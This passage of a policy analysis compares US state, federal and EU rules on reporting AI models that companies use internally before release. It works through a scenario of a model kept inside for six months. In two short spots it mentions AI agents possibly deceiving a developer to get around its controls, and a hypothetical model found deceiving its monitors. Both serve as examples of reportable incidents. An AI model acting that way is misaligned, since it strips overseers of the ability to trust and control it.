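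The final act instead requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need to see them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the act gives no such permission for the internal-use summaries. A few emergency officials might therefore know about a dangerous internal model when legislators do not.

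Companies must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A new capability does not count as an incident, however alarming, and neither does the theft of a model's weights unless someone is hurt as a result. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and is unlikely to have caused a billion dollars of damage. It would probably count only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

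The act forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. Groves concealed the Trinity test with a false story about an explosion at an ammunition magazine. An AI company would break the law if it invented a similar story to hide a dangerous model, but it could legally decline to comment.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. A company that saw great strategic value in secrecy could easily afford the fine, although it would also have to defend itself in court against the state's attorney general.

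### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law.

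The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs from SB 53 in ways that affect warning. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Officials may share the summaries with other government bodies. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's 15 days. A second violation can carry a $3 million penalty.

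New York also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but does not describe any model, so it would not expose a secret one. The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so one that ran entirely in California for a few dozen Californian staff might fall outside it.

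Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The law has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main new requirement is a yearly independent audit of every large developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

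An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would give auditors access to unredacted documents and bar them from having a financial interest in the company. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. To protect its secrets, the company could make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking.

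The audits check whether a company has followed the law's requirements and its own published procedures. An auditor could discover that staff had started using a powerful model before the company finished assessing it, and readers of the report might learn that the model existed. But if the company had followed every procedure, the auditor might have no reason to mention the model.

### What whistleblowers may say, and to whom

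Employees know the most about unreleased models, so protecting whistleblowers could do more to warn the public than any scheduled report. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

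The act's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something frightening would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations, and a new capability is not in itself a violation. The act also protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, so it would not have protected the insiders who described unreleased models to Mills in November 2026 for those disclosures.

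Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month and share the reports with directors every quarter. California and Illinois both have these requirements, although *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents them as an advance on California's approach. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

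### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk to society as a whole, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends. The Commission publishes a list of these models but must respect trade secrets.

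On paper this is the earliest warning that any current law provides. But the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also suggests that the rules need not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights, though it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their obligations. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out legal arguments for and against covering internal use. A company that used a model only to design its successor could argue either that this was research or that the successor was a product.

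A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and they publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, is 5 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

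The EU's fines are much larger than those in American states. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Federal rules in the United States

The United States briefly had a national rule that applied during training. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about current or planned training runs above 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

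On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release (Newsday, 2026). Participation is voluntary for developers. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), this order and Biden's earlier one both let the government see powerful models before the public does. But Biden's order applied as soon as a company was planning a training run, while Trump's applies only when a company is preparing to release a model, so it does not cover models that companies keep internal.

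Even the procedure for these reviews was confidential at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the procedure.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company doing secret government work might therefore have to disclose less than its competitors. The first title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte, concerns the governance of frontier AI.

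### Voluntary promises

California's law did not require Anthropic to publish its report on the unreleased Model 2. The company did so voluntarily, following version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. That version took effect in February 2026 and introduced published risk reports.

The same revision showed how easily a company can change such promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. State law makes such changes harder to hide. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. If a company wrote a promise of regular risk reports into that framework, the attorney general could fine it for breaking the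 promise, but the company could still remove the promise if it explained the change.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Evaluators working alongside staff could learn of a new capability within days. How much warning the public got would depend on whether the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission. The November news about unreleased models came from insiders rather than an evaluator's report.

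The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Auditors and board members may restrain a company, but the measures reported so far do not require them to tell the public anything.

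### A model kept inside from January to July 2027

Suppose that on 15 January 2027 a company finishes training a model that is much better at AI research than anything the public has seen. Its staff start using the model that day, and the company releases it on 15 July, with nothing going wrong in the meantime. The company has annual revenue above $500 million, operates the model in California, New York and Illinois, and sells its products in Europe.

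| Who learns of it | When | What they learn | Does the public learn too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | During training, if the AI Act applies this early | That the model will pass the threshold | Perhaps, from the Commission's list |
| Embedded evaluators, if the company has them | From January | What the model can do | Only if they may publish |
| State agencies | By mid-April | A summary of the risks of internal use | No |
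| Readers of a voluntary risk report | About 30 April | Whatever the company includes | Yes |
| Federal government, if the company volunteers | From mid-June | The results of its own tests | No |
| Everyone | 15 July | The launch report | Yes |

The risk report would come out in April if the company covers the period up to the end of March and publishes 30 days later, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. A company without such a policy could wait until July. The date for the state agencies holds if the company has finished an assessment by then and reports every three months. Their officials would read a summary of risks, which need not include test scores or even how far the model is ahead of earlier ones.

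American law alone would therefore allow the company to wait 181 days before disclosing the model, and the public would get no warning of any large effects that came sooner. By July the company might have used the model to build a better one, in which case the launch report would describe its second-best system. If the company cancelled the release, none of the American laws would ever require it to tell the public about the model.

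The public could get much more warning if the company let even one bank use the model from 1 March. That would count as deployment, so the company would have to publish its report by that day.

An accident would speed up reporting to officials but not to the public. Suppose the company discovers on 1 March that the model has been deceiving its monitors, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. The public might first read about the incident ten months later, in the annual reports that California and New York must send their legislators in January 2028. Those reports give only anonymised and combined information, so readers might not be able to tell which company was involved.

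### Objections on security and cost

Companies reasonably worry that reports about internal models would help thieves and rivals, just as announcing an early success could. California's legislators accepted part of this argument. They justified keeping assessments of internal use secret by finding that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That finding is a better reason to remove dangerous details than to withhold whole documents. SB 53 already lets companies redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They could redact a public summary of internal risks in the same way. The objection is stronger for a model whose existence alone would alarm or encourage a rival, because redaction can't hide that the model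 exists. A short delay before publication would protect the company for a while, and would harm the public less than six months of silence would.

Confidential reports also carry some risk, because a state agency that holds summaries from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. But a summary of risks is far less useful to a thief than the model's weights, which stay with the company.

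The industry's most successful objection on cost has been to delays before release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft of Trump's June order proposed a 90-day federal review, which the White House cut to 30 days after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. If a company waited the full 90 days, a competitor might overtake its model before anyone could buy it.

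This objection does not apply to reporting on internal models, because a company can keep using a model while officials or the public read about it. The work is also modest, since large developers already assess their models and the state laws let a system card double as the launch report. Complying with several states at once is a more serious burden, because a company may have to report one incident to three governments with different deadlines. But the three laws share most of their definitions, and a company that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's.

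Audits cost more, and there may not yet be enough qualified people to do them. New York and Illinois also make large developers pay for administering their laws. These expenses would be a heavy burden for a start-up, but the main duties do not apply to companies with revenue of $500 million or less. A small company that built a very capable model would therefore have to disclose even less. It would have to publish only basic facts at launch, such as the model's intended uses, and would not have to send any state a summary of the risks of using the model internally.
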